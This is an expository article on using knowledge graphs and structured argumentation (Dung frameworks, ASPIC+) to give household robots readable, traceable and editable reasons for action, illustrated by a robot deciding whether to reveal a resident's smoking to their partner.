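# Argumentation and knowledge graphs as explicit reasons for robot action

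## What is a reason for action, and when are a robot's reasons inspectable?

A reason for action is a consideration that bears on what to do or helps to explain what someone did. A robot that chooses between actions may later have to justify its choice. One way to build such a robot is to store the considerations as facts, rules and arguments that a person can read, and have the robot compute its choice from them. The two main techniques for this are knowledge graphs and structured argumentation. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, such as "cup, is on, table". Structured argumentation is a family of formal systems that build arguments from facts and rules and determine which arguments to accept.

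*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a household agent with a record that one resident has secretly smoked a cigarette. The agent must decide whether to disclose this to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. In the worked example, the stored reasons favour not disclosing it. Suppose the partner asks outright and the robot replies that it cannot say, because the matter is private. The refusal is consistent with *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for the social behaviour of household robots, under which a robot should never tell a resident's secret to the person the resident is keeping it from. It is harder to determine what "because" means in the robot's reply. The word could introduce a fact that really does count against telling, something the robot took into account, or whatever in the hardware, program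 or training produced the reply, even if privacy played no part.

### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers have a term for each of these readings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates with a Chancellor who is considering a tax on sugary drinks. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. For example, the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acts on. If the Chancellor introduces the tax because it will reduce child obesity, the same fact is both a normative and a motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would be her motivating reason but would not justify the tax.

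An explanatory reason is whatever explains why a behaviour occurred, whether or not the agent took it into account. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because they overslept. Oversleeping explains the absence, but the person did not consider it and decide to stay away because of it. They would be acting on that consideration only if, for example, they saw a doctor about their oversleeping.

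Motivating reasons can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona in the light of her infidelity, and she has been faithful. Nothing of the kind favours the killing, since the infidelity never happened, and what explains it is the fact that Othello believes in it. (Some philosophers would say that he acts for a false reason, others that he has only an apparent one.)

The smoker minds about privacy and has not agreed to disclosure, which is a normative reason for the robot to keep quiet, whatever the robot has in its memory. If the robot has stored that fact and its program counts it against answering, the stored item functions as a motivating reason. If the microphone cut out halfway through the question, so the robot fell back on a stock refusal, the faulty microphone is only an explanatory reason. The robot can also face an Othello case, for example if the smoker agreed to disclosure last week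 but the database still holds the old entry.

Normative reasons usually conflict. For example, the partner could make better-informed choices with the information, which is a reason to give it. But any such reason may be outweighed or otherwise defeated by another. So a robot that stores reasons needs to store those on both sides and have a method for resolving the conflict.

Saying that a stored item "does the job of" a motivating reason is deliberately cautious, because philosophers dispute whether a machine can act for reasons at all. Sandis grants that a robot's programming and surroundings contain reasons why it behaves as it does, and asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations that they take to favour an action. Watkins, in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, describes a standard picture on which only agents have normative reasons, so a robot that is not an agent would have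 none. Semler (2025), however, argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could act for moral reasons without being conscious. A Humean, who ties reasons to desires, would ask what in the robot corresponds to a desire. These questions can stay open here, because the notion of an inspectable reason depends only on what a given machine has stored and what the stored item does when the machine chooses.

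### One refusal, three designs

Three robots could give the partner the same polite refusal and have quite different things behind it.

The simplest robot to describe runs on a learned policy and states no reasons. *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, from Construction Physics, describes a policy as a mapping from inputs (the robot's own state, its sensor data and its instructions) to actions. Training fixes the numbers inside the network that does the mapping. If the trained robot keeps secrets, that tendency lies somewhere in those numbers, but the statement "the smoker has not consented" is not written anywhere among them. An engineer can still learn a good deal by experiment, for instance by changing who asks and checking whether the answer changes, but the result is a description of a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from the philosopher Warren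 Quinn in which someone turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, sees nothing to be said for doing so, and seems not to be acting for a reason. A policy alone likewise shows an observer only a disposition, though the robot may behave very well.

A second design keeps the policy and adds a module, now usually a language model, that explains the behaviour afterwards. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that if this module has no access to the robot's real capabilities, decision-making and execution records, it may confabulate, producing plausible language unrelated to what the robot did. The usual remedy is logging. In one system they describe, the robot's execution logs go into a database, and the language model retrieves the relevant entries and summarises them. This should work well for a question such as where the robot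 put the cup, but it helps less with explaining the refusal. The log of a learned policy would show who spoke and what the robot replied, but the reason for refusing would have to come from somewhere else. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, also acknowledge that arguments reconstructed in hindsight for a black-box system might be rationalisations that do not reflect the true reasons.

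The remaining design computes the choice from stored reasons. In the smoking example, the robot stores the facts that the information belongs to the smoker, that the partner would receive it and that the smoker has not consented. It also stores a weight of 3 for the smoker's concern for privacy and a weight of 2 for the partner's concern for autonomy. The privacy argument is stronger, so the program concludes that it should not disclose the information. When this robot cites privacy, it cites a reason that was used to make the decision. Baum and colleagues call explanation a by-product of such a process, because the arguments that produced the decision remain available to anyone who asks about it later.

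Researchers have built versions of this for some years. In a demonstration from *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), a person tells a robot to destroy a mug and it declines "because destroy is forbidden action". The reply names the rule behind the refusal. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. It has a rule for buying whatever its user wants and a stronger rule against stealing, and it uses those rules to answer the user's questions afterwards. *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a robot that plans how to rearrange blocks from stored facts, defaults and rules about the effects of its actions. When asked why it wants to pick up the blue block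 first, it finds the rules and beliefs relevant to that step and inserts them into a prewritten template.

Baum and colleagues argue that tuning a robot's rewards is not enough, and that designers need explicit constraints to rule out some choices in advance. In their example, a hospital robot has enough battery to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and further emergencies are likely. A robot that maximises expected reward may leave the patient and go to recharge. They think it ought not to, and that even someone who disagrees should see that nobody would trust a robot after watching it leave. Their argument for constraints is persuasive, but it does not show that a designer can write down every consideration that matters. This is the greatest weakness of the stored-reason design, because the robot cannot take into account anything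 that nobody has stored. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot discover a new morally relevant value in a situation. Their example leaves out the health risks of smoking, so the program will ignore those risks until someone adds rules for health.

### Four conditions

An inspectable reason, then, is a consideration that is readable, traceable to its sources, used in the choice, and changeable.

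Readability depends on the reader. Most people can understand an entry such as "smoker, owns, this information", but only people with the training can understand a logical formula, so Sridharan's robot turns its formulas into sentences from a controlled vocabulary. A single number from inside a neural network can be printed out, but nobody can tell what it means by reading it.

Tracing a reason means finding out where it came from and how it led to the conclusion. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which a system can justify withholding an effective drug by citing the patient's allergy and the drug's class. The justification includes both facts and the step that connects them. The weights in the smoking example are harder to trace. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would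 usually assign such weights, or that the system would infer them from context. A reader who finds the figure 3 with no record of its origin can see which reason prevailed, but not why it should have.

The most important requirement for a real reason is that the machine uses it. This requirement has a precedent in the "KR Hypothesis" of the computer scientist Brian Smith, which Delgrande and colleagues quote. According to Smith, any intelligent system will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as an account of what it knows, and those structures will help cause its behaviour. Delgrande and colleagues acknowledge that whether intelligence requires such structures is an open question, but readability and causal influence are still good properties for an inspector to check. A robot could store a readable, easily edited list of household rules that its controller never consults.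 The natural test is to delete a rule and run the decision again. If the choice stays the same, either the rule was not used or another stored reason was enough without it, and the inspector has to remove that reason as well to find out which.

The last condition is that a person can correct the reason and that later choices follow the correction. Delgrande and colleagues count this among the main advantages of stored knowledge, because a person can add, remove or repair an entry without changing the reasoning procedures. In the smoking example, the only edit needed is to record that the smoker has consented. The rule against disclosure then no longer applies, so the partner's argument is the only one left and the robot answers the question. With a learned policy, the engineer would have to retrain it or give it a new instruction, then test whether the change had worked. But easy editing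 also carries a risk because, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues point out, the people affected could misstate their preferences to control which arguments win.

Changing a fact and rerunning the decision also helps with questions other than "why". Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions the participants would want to ask the robots. The participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance rating. A robot with stored reasons can work out a hypothetical case the same way as a real one, at least where its rules cover the case.

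A reason can meet all four conditions and still be a bad one. The corrupt Chancellor's reason, for example, would meet them all if she wrote it into a robot.

### Robots in 2026, and the older methods

The most prominent robots of 2026 do not work this way. Most run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state, and output a series of movements. *ZimaBlue* (2026) calls these models a central paradigm for general-purpose robot control, and *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds the field converging on them. Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use the architecture, but is not certain it will remain the main one. A related type, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the world-action model, also predicts how the scene will change as it chooses movements.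 Such a prediction may be useful to an overseer, but it does not include the reasons for or against bringing that change about.

These robots are also on their way into homes. In September 2026 Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Its competitor 1X is taking pre-orders for a home robot at $20,000. Even while they remain unreliable at chores, these robots will be in the room when people talk.

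Engineers have not settled on a single network that runs from camera to motor, either. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) controls a humanoid without a learned vision-language-action model. Instead, a general vision-language model uses a memory of the space and calls ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. The robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. A neural network still makes the decisions, but they are now separate from the movements, so a designer could add stored reasons between the two to permit or block a skill, even a learned one such as grasping a cup.

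The methods for such a layer are much older than the networks. In the late 1950s John McCarthy specified the Advice Taker, a program that would reason from statements in logic. In the 1960s researchers began to store knowledge in semantic networks, which join concepts by labelled links and are the ancestors of today's knowledge graphs. Delgrande and colleagues date the field of knowledge representation from a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. In the same period the robot Shakey planned its movements from a symbolic description of its rooms. Classical logic handles rules with exceptions badly, because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Birds normally fly, for example, but the conclusion that a particular bird flies should be withdrawn if it turns out to be a penguin. Around 1980 researchers published several logics that allowed such withdrawals, and during the 1980s others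 extended semantic networks to handle exceptions. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung gave a general account of which arguments are acceptable when some attack others, and the system behind the smoking example builds on it.

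## How can a robot's knowledge be stored as a graph and reasoned over?

Each labelled link in a knowledge graph, together with the two things it joins, forms a triple. If a robot has stored "cup, is on, table" and "table, is in, kitchen", a program can start at the cup, follow two links and reach the kitchen. To conclude that the cup is in the kitchen, the program needs a rule, such as one stating that whatever rests on a thing is in the same room as that thing. The ontology contains rules like this and defines the classes and relations that the graph uses. A household ontology might define residents and guests as kinds of person, so any rule about persons covers both.

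A readable rule can still be wrong. *Knowledge Representation & Reasoning*, an online course from Integrated E-Learning 4 Cognitive Robotics, gives the example of a rule that perishable food is in the refrigerator. A robot with this rule will conclude that the milk is in the refrigerator even when it is on the counter. The course calls stored statements "facts", as logicians do, but warns that on a robot they are often only beliefs, which nobody can guarantee are true.

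A plain triple also has no room for details about the link itself, such as when the robot learned it and from whom. In *Iris*, a thesis on a chatbot for a shop robot, Xu (2023) compares two ways of storing graphs. A link can have properties in a labelled property graph, but not in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the web standard for triples, where a link has no identity of its own. Someone inspecting the robot's reasons needs such details, because "A, consented to, disclosure" is of little use without a date and a source. An RDF graph can hold them too, but the designer first has to represent the act of consent as a node with its own links to a person, a date and a source.

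### Answering a question by matching graphs

Conceptual graphs are an older formalism related to today's knowledge graphs, with an exact definition of what it means to answer a question. *Conceptual Graphs as a Universal Knowledge Representation* (Sowa, 1992) describes them as a synthesis of semantic networks, logic (including the diagrams in which the philosopher Charles Peirce wrote it) and the dependency graphs of linguistics. Relations are themselves nodes, so a single relation can join three things, as in "the robot tells B a secret", which a single triple cannot express.

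The basic operation is a graph homomorphism. Baget and Mugnier (2011) call their version projection in *Extensions of Simple Conceptual Graphs*. A query is a small graph in which some nodes are blanks, such as "some person". To answer it, a program looks for a mapping π from every query node to a node in the fact graph. For every link r(u, v) in the query, the facts must contain a link r′(π(u), π(v)), where r′ is r or a special case of it. A node can also map to one of a more specific type, so a query about a person can match a resident, but a query about a resident can't match someone the robot has stored only as a person. If each named individual has only one node, such a mapping exists exactly when the query follows logically from the facts.

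Baget and Mugnier argue that people can follow this kind of reasoning because they can see the match. They cite an experiment in which humanities students with no prior knowledge of conceptual graphs used them to index library documents, with a vocabulary of about 400,000 types. A senior librarian judged the results to be high quality. This is an encouraging sign that the graphs are readable, although describing a book is probably easier than checking a robot's grounds for refusing to answer.

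### The smoking example as a graph

The smoking case can serve as an illustrative example, with A for the smoker and B for the partner who asks. In the original version, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues enter by hand that A owns the information and that B would receive it. Here the robot derives both from more basic links, in which "record-1" is its own record of the event:

```
A         -- is a -->        resident
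B         -- is a -->        resident
A         -- partner of -->  B
A         -- did -->         smoking-1
record-1  -- is about -->    smoking-1
B         -- asks for -->    record-1
```

It also has two rules:

- If a person did something and a record is about it, that person owns the record.
- If a person asks for a record, that person would receive it.

The condition of a rule is a small graph too, so the program applies a rule by the same kind of matching. It maps the ownership rule's "person" to A, "something" to smoking-1 and "record" to record-1, and then adds the conclusion to the facts. The rule about receiving works the same way with B. The graph now contains two more links:

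```
A         -- owns -->           record-1
B         -- would receive -->  record-1
```

The ownership rule reflects a view about privacy that a household could dispute. If A had smoked in B's car, B might reasonably claim a right to know as well. An inspector can at least find the rule and challenge it.

The privacy rule of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues applies to an owner who is not the receiver, so the robot has to look for one. Matching can find an owner, because "a person owns a record" maps onto A and record-1. It cannot establish that A would not receive record-1, because a homomorphism can only find links that exist. Baget and Mugnier's basic graphs can express "there is" and "and", but not negation.

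### What a missing link means

Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. Delgrande and colleagues point out that standard relational databases handle negation this way. The graph has no link from A to the record as a receiver, so the program treats A as a non-receiver and the query returns A. The robot has then established that there is a privacy concern, but it needs structured argumentation to decide whether to tell B.

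Under the open-world assumption, a missing link only means that the fact is unknown, so the query has no certain answer. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the usual language for ontologies on the web, works this way. A program that carried on without a certain answer would have found no privacy concern and might tell B everything, even though this assumption sounds like the more careful one.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues avoid the choice by storing negative facts explicitly. Their axioms include statements that A is not the receiver and that B is not the owner. This works under either assumption, but it scales badly. With five people and 200 records, the robot would need up to 1,000 statements about who would receive what, nearly all of them negative, and some would change whenever someone walked into the room.

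A designer can also avoid the "not" by rewording the query to look for a person who owns the record and a different person who would receive it. The word "different" is necessary because a homomorphism may send two nodes of the query to the same fact, so if A were the one asking, A would fill both places. Baget and Mugnier use a relation called "dif" to mark two nodes as distinct individuals, so the robot would need a stored link "A, dif, B".

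The two queries are not equivalent, however, even though both look like fair translations of "someone else's private information". Suppose A and B ask together. A is now a receiver, so the graph contains no owner who is not a receiver, and the original query finds no privacy concern even though B is about to hear A's secret. The reworded query still detects the concern, matching A as the owner and B as the receiver. A's question could count as consent to telling B, but that would need its own rule.

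Integrated E-Learning 4 Cognitive Robotics notes that one object may have several symbols. For example, a face recogniser might store person A as "person-17" when A is wearing a hat. OWL allows for this because it does not assume that different names refer to different people.

How much harm the closed-world assumption does depends on which link is missing:

| Missing link | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading | Result if the closed-world reading is wrong |
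|---|---|---|---|
| A, consented to, telling B | A has not consented | Unknown | The robot keeps quiet for no good reason |
| Guest, can hear, robot | The guest cannot hear | Unknown | The guest learns the secret |
| A, would receive, record-1 | A is not a receiver | Unknown | The robot raises a privacy concern for someone who is listening |

A designer can therefore close the world for some relations, so that a missing link counts as false, and leave it open for others, so that a missing link counts as unknown. Consent suits a closed world because residents can record it explicitly, and if a record is missing, the likely error is that the robot stays silent when it could have spoken. Earshot is better left open, since cameras and microphones miss people. The household benchmark *LUDIUS* also requires a robot to report truthfully when it lacks information. A robot that treats every missing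 link as false cannot do this, because it cannot distinguish "nobody else is listening" from "I cannot tell who is listening".

### The cost of inference

If a query has k nodes and the fact graph has n, there are nᵏ ways to map the query's nodes to the graph's. Five query nodes and 1,000 graph nodes give 10¹⁵ possible mappings. In practice, the types and links rule out nearly all of these immediately, and the query about A's record would take no noticeable time. But deciding whether a valid mapping exists is NP-complete in general. A program can check a proposed mapping quickly, but the known methods for finding one can take exponential time in the hardest cases. The difficulty depends largely on the query's shape. For example, a program can efficiently answer a query that has no loops, even when the graph is large.

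Rules can make reasoning over the graph much harder. The two rules in the example only add links between things already in the graph, but a rule can also add a new individual. Baget and Mugnier give the example that every researcher is a member of some project. For a researcher with no known project, this rule adds an unnamed one, which is harmless. But the rule that every person has a mother, who is also a person, adds a mother, then her mother, and so on without end.

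With unrestricted rules of this kind, inference is undecidable but still semi-decidable. If the answer to a query is yes, a systematic search will eventually find it, but if the answer is no, the search may run forever. This is a problem for a robot that applies the closed-world assumption to consent, because it has to establish that it cannot derive A's consent, and its search may never finish.

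The simplest remedy is to forbid rules from introducing unnamed individuals. Baget and Mugnier call such rules range restricted. With n things and r relations that each join two things, the graph can hold at most r × n² links, so the program must eventually run out of links to add. For 1,000 things and 20 relations, the limit is 20 million. Deduction is then NP-complete, as matching alone is. However, the robot can no longer reason about "whoever moved the cup" unless it has a name for that person. *Worst-case Optimal Query Answering for Greedy Sets of Existential Rules* (2014) deals with a less drastic restriction, under which rules can introduce new individuals and query answering remains decidable.

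Delgrande and colleagues describe another compromise, in which a practical system uses an incomplete procedure that answers faster but misses some valid conclusions. That may be tolerable in a route planner, but a robot that acts on stored reasons can miss an objection to what it is about to do.

A designer must also decide whether a sentence such as "every record has an owner" is a rule or a constraint. As a rule, it adds an unnamed owner to any record that lacks one. As a constraint in Baget and Mugnier's system, it makes the whole knowledge base inconsistent until someone adds the missing owner, and the program is not allowed to deduce anything from an inconsistent base. The constraint exposes the error, but it would be drastic on a household robot, because one record without an owner would also stop the robot from deducing where the kettle is.

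### Graphs on real robots

KnowRob is the longest-running attempt to give robots this kind of knowledge. Researchers in Munich began it in the late 2000s, and a second version followed in 2018 after the work had moved to Bremen. It combines OWL ontologies with the logic-programming language Prolog, and it computes some links only when a query needs them. For example, it can work out whether the cup is on the table from their estimated positions, so nobody has to keep an "is on" link up to date. KnowRob also mixes the two assumptions about missing links. OWL treats a missing link as unknown, but Prolog's standard "not" treats a link as false if it can't be proved.

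Knowledge is only one part of such a robot. The CRAM architecture of EASE (2023), a research centre in Bremen, has a framework for knowledge representation and reasoning, and separate components for plans, perception and action.

A 3D scene graph links a knowledge graph to a map. Its nodes each have a position in space and usually form layers, from the building through its rooms down to objects and people. The robot builds the graph from camera and depth images. A neural network labels regions of each image, and the program merges sightings that seem to be of the same object, then derives relations such as "is on" either from geometry or with a language model. The robot could use such a graph to find out who is in the room when B asks about the cigarette, but the graph would contain nothing about ownership or consent unless a designer added those relations. The domestic robot of Lemaignan,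 Warnier and colleagues (2017) also monitors the scene from other people's perspectives, which would help it work out what B could already have seen.

Engineers have had trouble reusing this work. According to *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025), real deployments remain tied to particular hardware and software, and their knowledge is often isolated and hard-coded. The paper proposes a single ontology for the four subjects in its title. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (2025) finds that earlier ontologies mostly define what a plan is, and only some cover properties such as its cost. A robot needs stored facts about both plans to explain why it chose one over the other.

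A robot's actions can also be described at different levels of detail. *Scrutable Robot Actions Using a Hierarchical Ontological Model* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2022) proposes a layered model of a robot's knowledge that lets a person expand the robot's sequence of actions into finer steps. The layered conceptual graphs of Croitoru, Compatangelo and Mellish (2005) are a forerunner of this model. In these graphs, a relation node can expand into a more detailed graph, and projection can still be used to answer queries. *Representing Multi-Scale Datalog +/- Using Hierarchical Graphs* (Croitoru and Croitoru, 2016) later applied the same kind of expansion to Datalog+/-, a family of rule languages.

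For example, "serve tea to B" might break down into fetching a cup, filling it and carrying it to B, and "fetch a cup" into opening the cupboard and grasping a cup. Someone who wants to know why the robot opened the cupboard can read upwards and find that it was fetching a cup in order to serve tea. Reading downwards explains how the robot carried out the task. The reason for serving tea at all has to come from a fact outside this breakdown, such as B having asked for it.

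The right level of detail also depends on the listener. A resident who asks why the robot is in the kitchen presumably does not want to hear about its grip on the cupboard door. *From Sensors to Sense* (Pomarlan, Porzel and colleagues, 2018) links KnowRob's ontology to a linguistic one, with the aim of building robots that explain their actions aloud as they perform them, in as much detail as the user and the question require.

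### Where the facts come from

Xu's shop robot writes data about its tasks into a graph as it works, so the chatbot can answer questions about what the robot is doing as well as about the products. To build the graph's structure, Xu converted a set of standard robotics ontologies into 92 classes and 137 relationships, filtered them by hand, and added some concepts from other ontologies, ending up with 40 classes and 71 relationships. Such choices limit what can become a reason, because a robot cannot store a consideration in terms that its ontology lacks.

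Sensors supply most of what a robot knows about the present. They misidentify objects, count one object twice and leave outdated links in the graph. If the robot mistakes a pen in A's hand for a cigarette, it will derive an owner, a receiver and a privacy concern for an event that never happened, even though every later step in its reasoning is correct. Some systems attach a probability to each link. The designer then has to decide how probable a link must be before a rule may use it.

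General knowledge, such as what people do with cups, often comes from the web. ConceptNet is a large public graph of everyday associations, WordNet organises English words by meaning, and DBpedia contains facts extracted from Wikipedia. In *Commonsense Reasoning with Argumentation for Cognitive Robotics*, Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021) use all three to extend a household robot's graph, and acknowledge that crowd-sourced graphs contain noise. To decide whether an action can be performed on an object, their program extracts the parts of ConceptNet around the words for the action and the object, and scores how closely the two parts are related. If the score passes a threshold, the program links the action to the object in the robot's graph.

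They set the threshold by training on action-object pairs from a collection of short videos. A pair counted as a positive example if the action and object appeared together in a video's description, while people labelled the negative examples by hand. The paper gives no error rate for the resulting links. A link produced this way looks exactly like one that a person typed in, although it is based on a similarity score. Other systems fill gaps with learned embeddings, which predict links from lists of numbers and are even harder to explain. Even a correct link from the web only concerns cups or people in general, and ConceptNet has no information about what A has agreed to.

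Users can object that an answer is wrong or incomplete, and the program argues back. If the user still disagrees, the program accepts the correction only if a trusted external source supports it. The program raises or lowers each source's trust score depending on who wins these arguments. This lets people repair the graph, but a source could gain trust because a user gave up, so the score may not reflect the source's accuracy.

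Missing links, whatever their cause, can be dangerous under a closed-world assumption, which treats them as false. The 2026 paper *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* describes a dietary assistant whose graph links people to their allergens, dishes to their ingredients and ingredients to their allergens. The assistant must back its advice with evidence from the graph. A chain of links from a dish to the user's allergen is a clear reason against recommending it. But if nobody has linked the sauce to peanuts, a closed-world program will find no objection to serving the dish to someone with a peanut allergy.

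Text is another source, and it can supply reasons as well as facts. *AKReF* (Bhattacharjee and Anand, 2025) turns argumentative writing into a graph of premises, rules and conclusions, using marker words such as "because" and "therefore" to locate the rules. In one example, an object appears red and therefore is red, unless a red light is shining on it. Because "therefore" has its own node, the graph can show that the red light is an objection to the inference. An annotation that only links premises to conclusions would miss this. The method starts from text in which the premises, conclusions and relations are already marked, and its main illustration is a single student essay. It also depends on marker words, which can be ambiguous ("since" can introduce a reason or a date) and which people often leave out in conversation.

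A language model can do the marking, or write the links directly from speech. It handles loose wording far better than a list of marker words, but it can also add a link that nobody stated, drop a "not" or merge two people with the same name. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), users explore and extend a rule base in ordinary language through a language model, while a separate formal program determines which conclusions follow. This prevents the language model from simply making up a conclusion, but it can still mistranslate a premise. If A says "I never said you could tell B" and the model stores "A, consented to, telling B", the formal program will reason correctly from a false premise, so the robot should read the new link back to A before using it.

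## How does structured argumentation build reasons for and against an action?

In the smoking example, the graph records that A owns record-1, which is a reason not to tell B about the cigarette, but also that B would receive record-1, which is a reason to tell B. Structured argumentation turns each fact into an argument so that a program can work out which argument should prevail.

### Which arguments to accept

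The standard way to choose between conflicting arguments comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His framework ignores the content of the arguments and consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to vacuum the living room:

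- a: Vacuum, because there are crumbs on the floor.
- b: Do not vacuum, because the baby is asleep in there.
- c: The baby is not in there, because its father has just taken it out.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For example, if b is the only argument that attacks a, and c attacks b, then {c} defends a. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains every argument it defends is complete.

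Dung writes F(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends. To find the grounded extension, which is the smallest complete set, a program starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes:

```
F(∅)      = {c}       nothing attacks c, so it needs no defence
F({c})    = {a, c}    c attacks b, the only attacker of a
F({a, c}) = {a, c}    no change, so the program stops
```

The grounded extension is {a, c}, so the robot vacuums the crumbs. If the father brings the baby back, c no longer applies, the grounded extension becomes {b}, and the robot does not vacuum.

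Arguments can also attack each other. In Dung's example, one argument is that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and so is the grounded extension. Yet each argument on its own forms an admissible set, because it attacks its only attacker. An admissible set that is not contained in a larger one is a preferred extension, and this framework has two. Both are also stable extensions, meaning that they are conflict-free and attack every argument outside them. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable one. The simplest such framework is a single argument that attacks itself. Dung rejected the common opinion that a knowledge base with no stable extension must contain a bug.

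Membership in every preferred extension is a weaker test than membership in the grounded extension. Suppose one witness reports that the father took the baby out, and another reports that the grandmother did. The reports attack each other, and each attacks b. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one for each report, and both contain a. A program that accepts every argument the preferred extensions share would start vacuuming. That is reasonable if one of the witnesses must be right, but both could be wrong.

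The grounded extension is therefore the cautious choice for a robot. There is always exactly one, but it may not settle the question, in which case the designer has to supply a default. That default should depend on the situation, because staying silent is sensible when the robot might reveal a secret but terrible when it might need to warn of a fire.

### Building arguments from rules

ASPIC+ specifies how to construct an argument and why one argument attacks another, which Dung's theory leaves out. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use it for their household agent. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes it as a framework for specifying systems, since the designer still has to choose the language, the rules and the preferences.

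The designer sorts the starting information into axioms, which no argument can attack, and ordinary premises, which arguments can attack. Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule, such as "anyone in Holland Park is in London", guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule, such as "witnesses usually tell the truth", only creates a presumption.

Rules about action nearly always have to be defeasible. *Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo, 2011) discusses what McCarthy called the qualification problem. A driver starting a car checks for the key but not for an obstruction in the tailpipe, and nobody could list every condition the engine needs to start. It is sensible to expect an action to work unless there is a known reason it won't, and to withdraw that expectation if one turns up. Norms have the same difficulty. A designer who wants a rule against revealing secrets can't list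 every circumstance in which revealing one would be fine.

An ASPIC+ argument is a tree with premises at the bottom, rules joining them to intermediate conclusions, and the final conclusion at the top. Modgil and Prakken illustrate the possible attacks with a dispute. Somebody argues that John was in Holland Park one morning and therefore in London, but Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about that time. Jan's statement contradicts the claim that John was in Holland Park. This undermines the argument if the claim is an ordinary premise, and rebuts it if the claim is a conclusion drawn by a defeasible rule from the fact that somebody saw John there.

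It then emerges that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park and that Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a motive to lie, so the rule about truthful witnesses does not apply to him, but it does not show that John was not in Amsterdam. This kind of attack is called an undercut. ASPIC+ makes undercuts possible by giving each defeasible rule a name. An argument that concludes "rule r does not apply" undercuts every argument that uses r. Strict rules cannot be undercut, and anyone who doubts the conclusion of one has to find fault with something earlier in the argument.

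A successful attack is called a defeat. A rebuttal or an undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is strictly weaker than the part it attacks, so two rebutting arguments of equal strength defeat each other. An undercut succeeds regardless of preferences. This is reasonable because the weight a witness's testimony usually carries is irrelevant once there is a specific reason to disregard it.

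ASPIC+ offers two main ways to compare the strength of whole arguments, which Modgil and Prakken illustrate with a professor who snores in a library. One argument goes from snoring to misbehaviour to exclusion, and the other goes from being a professor to not being excludable. Suppose that the rule from misbehaviour to exclusion is the strongest, followed by the rule protecting professors and then the rule that snoring is misbehaviour. The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible rules, so the professor has to leave. The weakest-link principle also counts the weaker rule about snoring, so the professor stays if the evidence of snoring is also weaker than the evidence that this is a professor.

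Some researchers prefer the last-link verdict here because they see the conflict as one between two rules about access. But the preference reverses when arguments with the same structure concern a factual question. Suppose someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, Scots probably like whisky, and fitness lovers probably don't. For a fitness lover born in Scotland, the uncertainty about whether they are Scottish should weaken the whole argument that they like whisky. Last-link therefore suits reasoning about norms and weakest-link suits reasoning about evidence, and a robot deciding what to do usually has to handle both.

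### The disclosure case

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues separate the two kinds of question by treating all the non-moral facts as axioms. Their program builds arguments only about what matters morally, using the last-link principle. The drawback is that doubt about what the robot saw cannot weaken the program's arguments.

The example uses two values, privacy and autonomy, and a number for how strongly the information about the cigarette bears on each value for each person:

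| Value | A (the smoker) | B (the partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

A concern has to reach a threshold of 2 to count. B's privacy falls short, and the other three concerns become ordinary premises. The axioms are that A owns the information and B does not, that B would receive it and A would not, and that A has not consented. In plain words, the four defeasible rules are:

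```
r1   x owns the information, x would not receive it
        ⇒  x has a privacy concern
r2   x has a privacy concern, the information bears on x's privacy
        ⇒  do not tell
r3   x has consented, x owns the information
        ⇒  r2 does not apply to x
r4   x would receive the information, it bears on x's autonomy
        ⇒  tell
```

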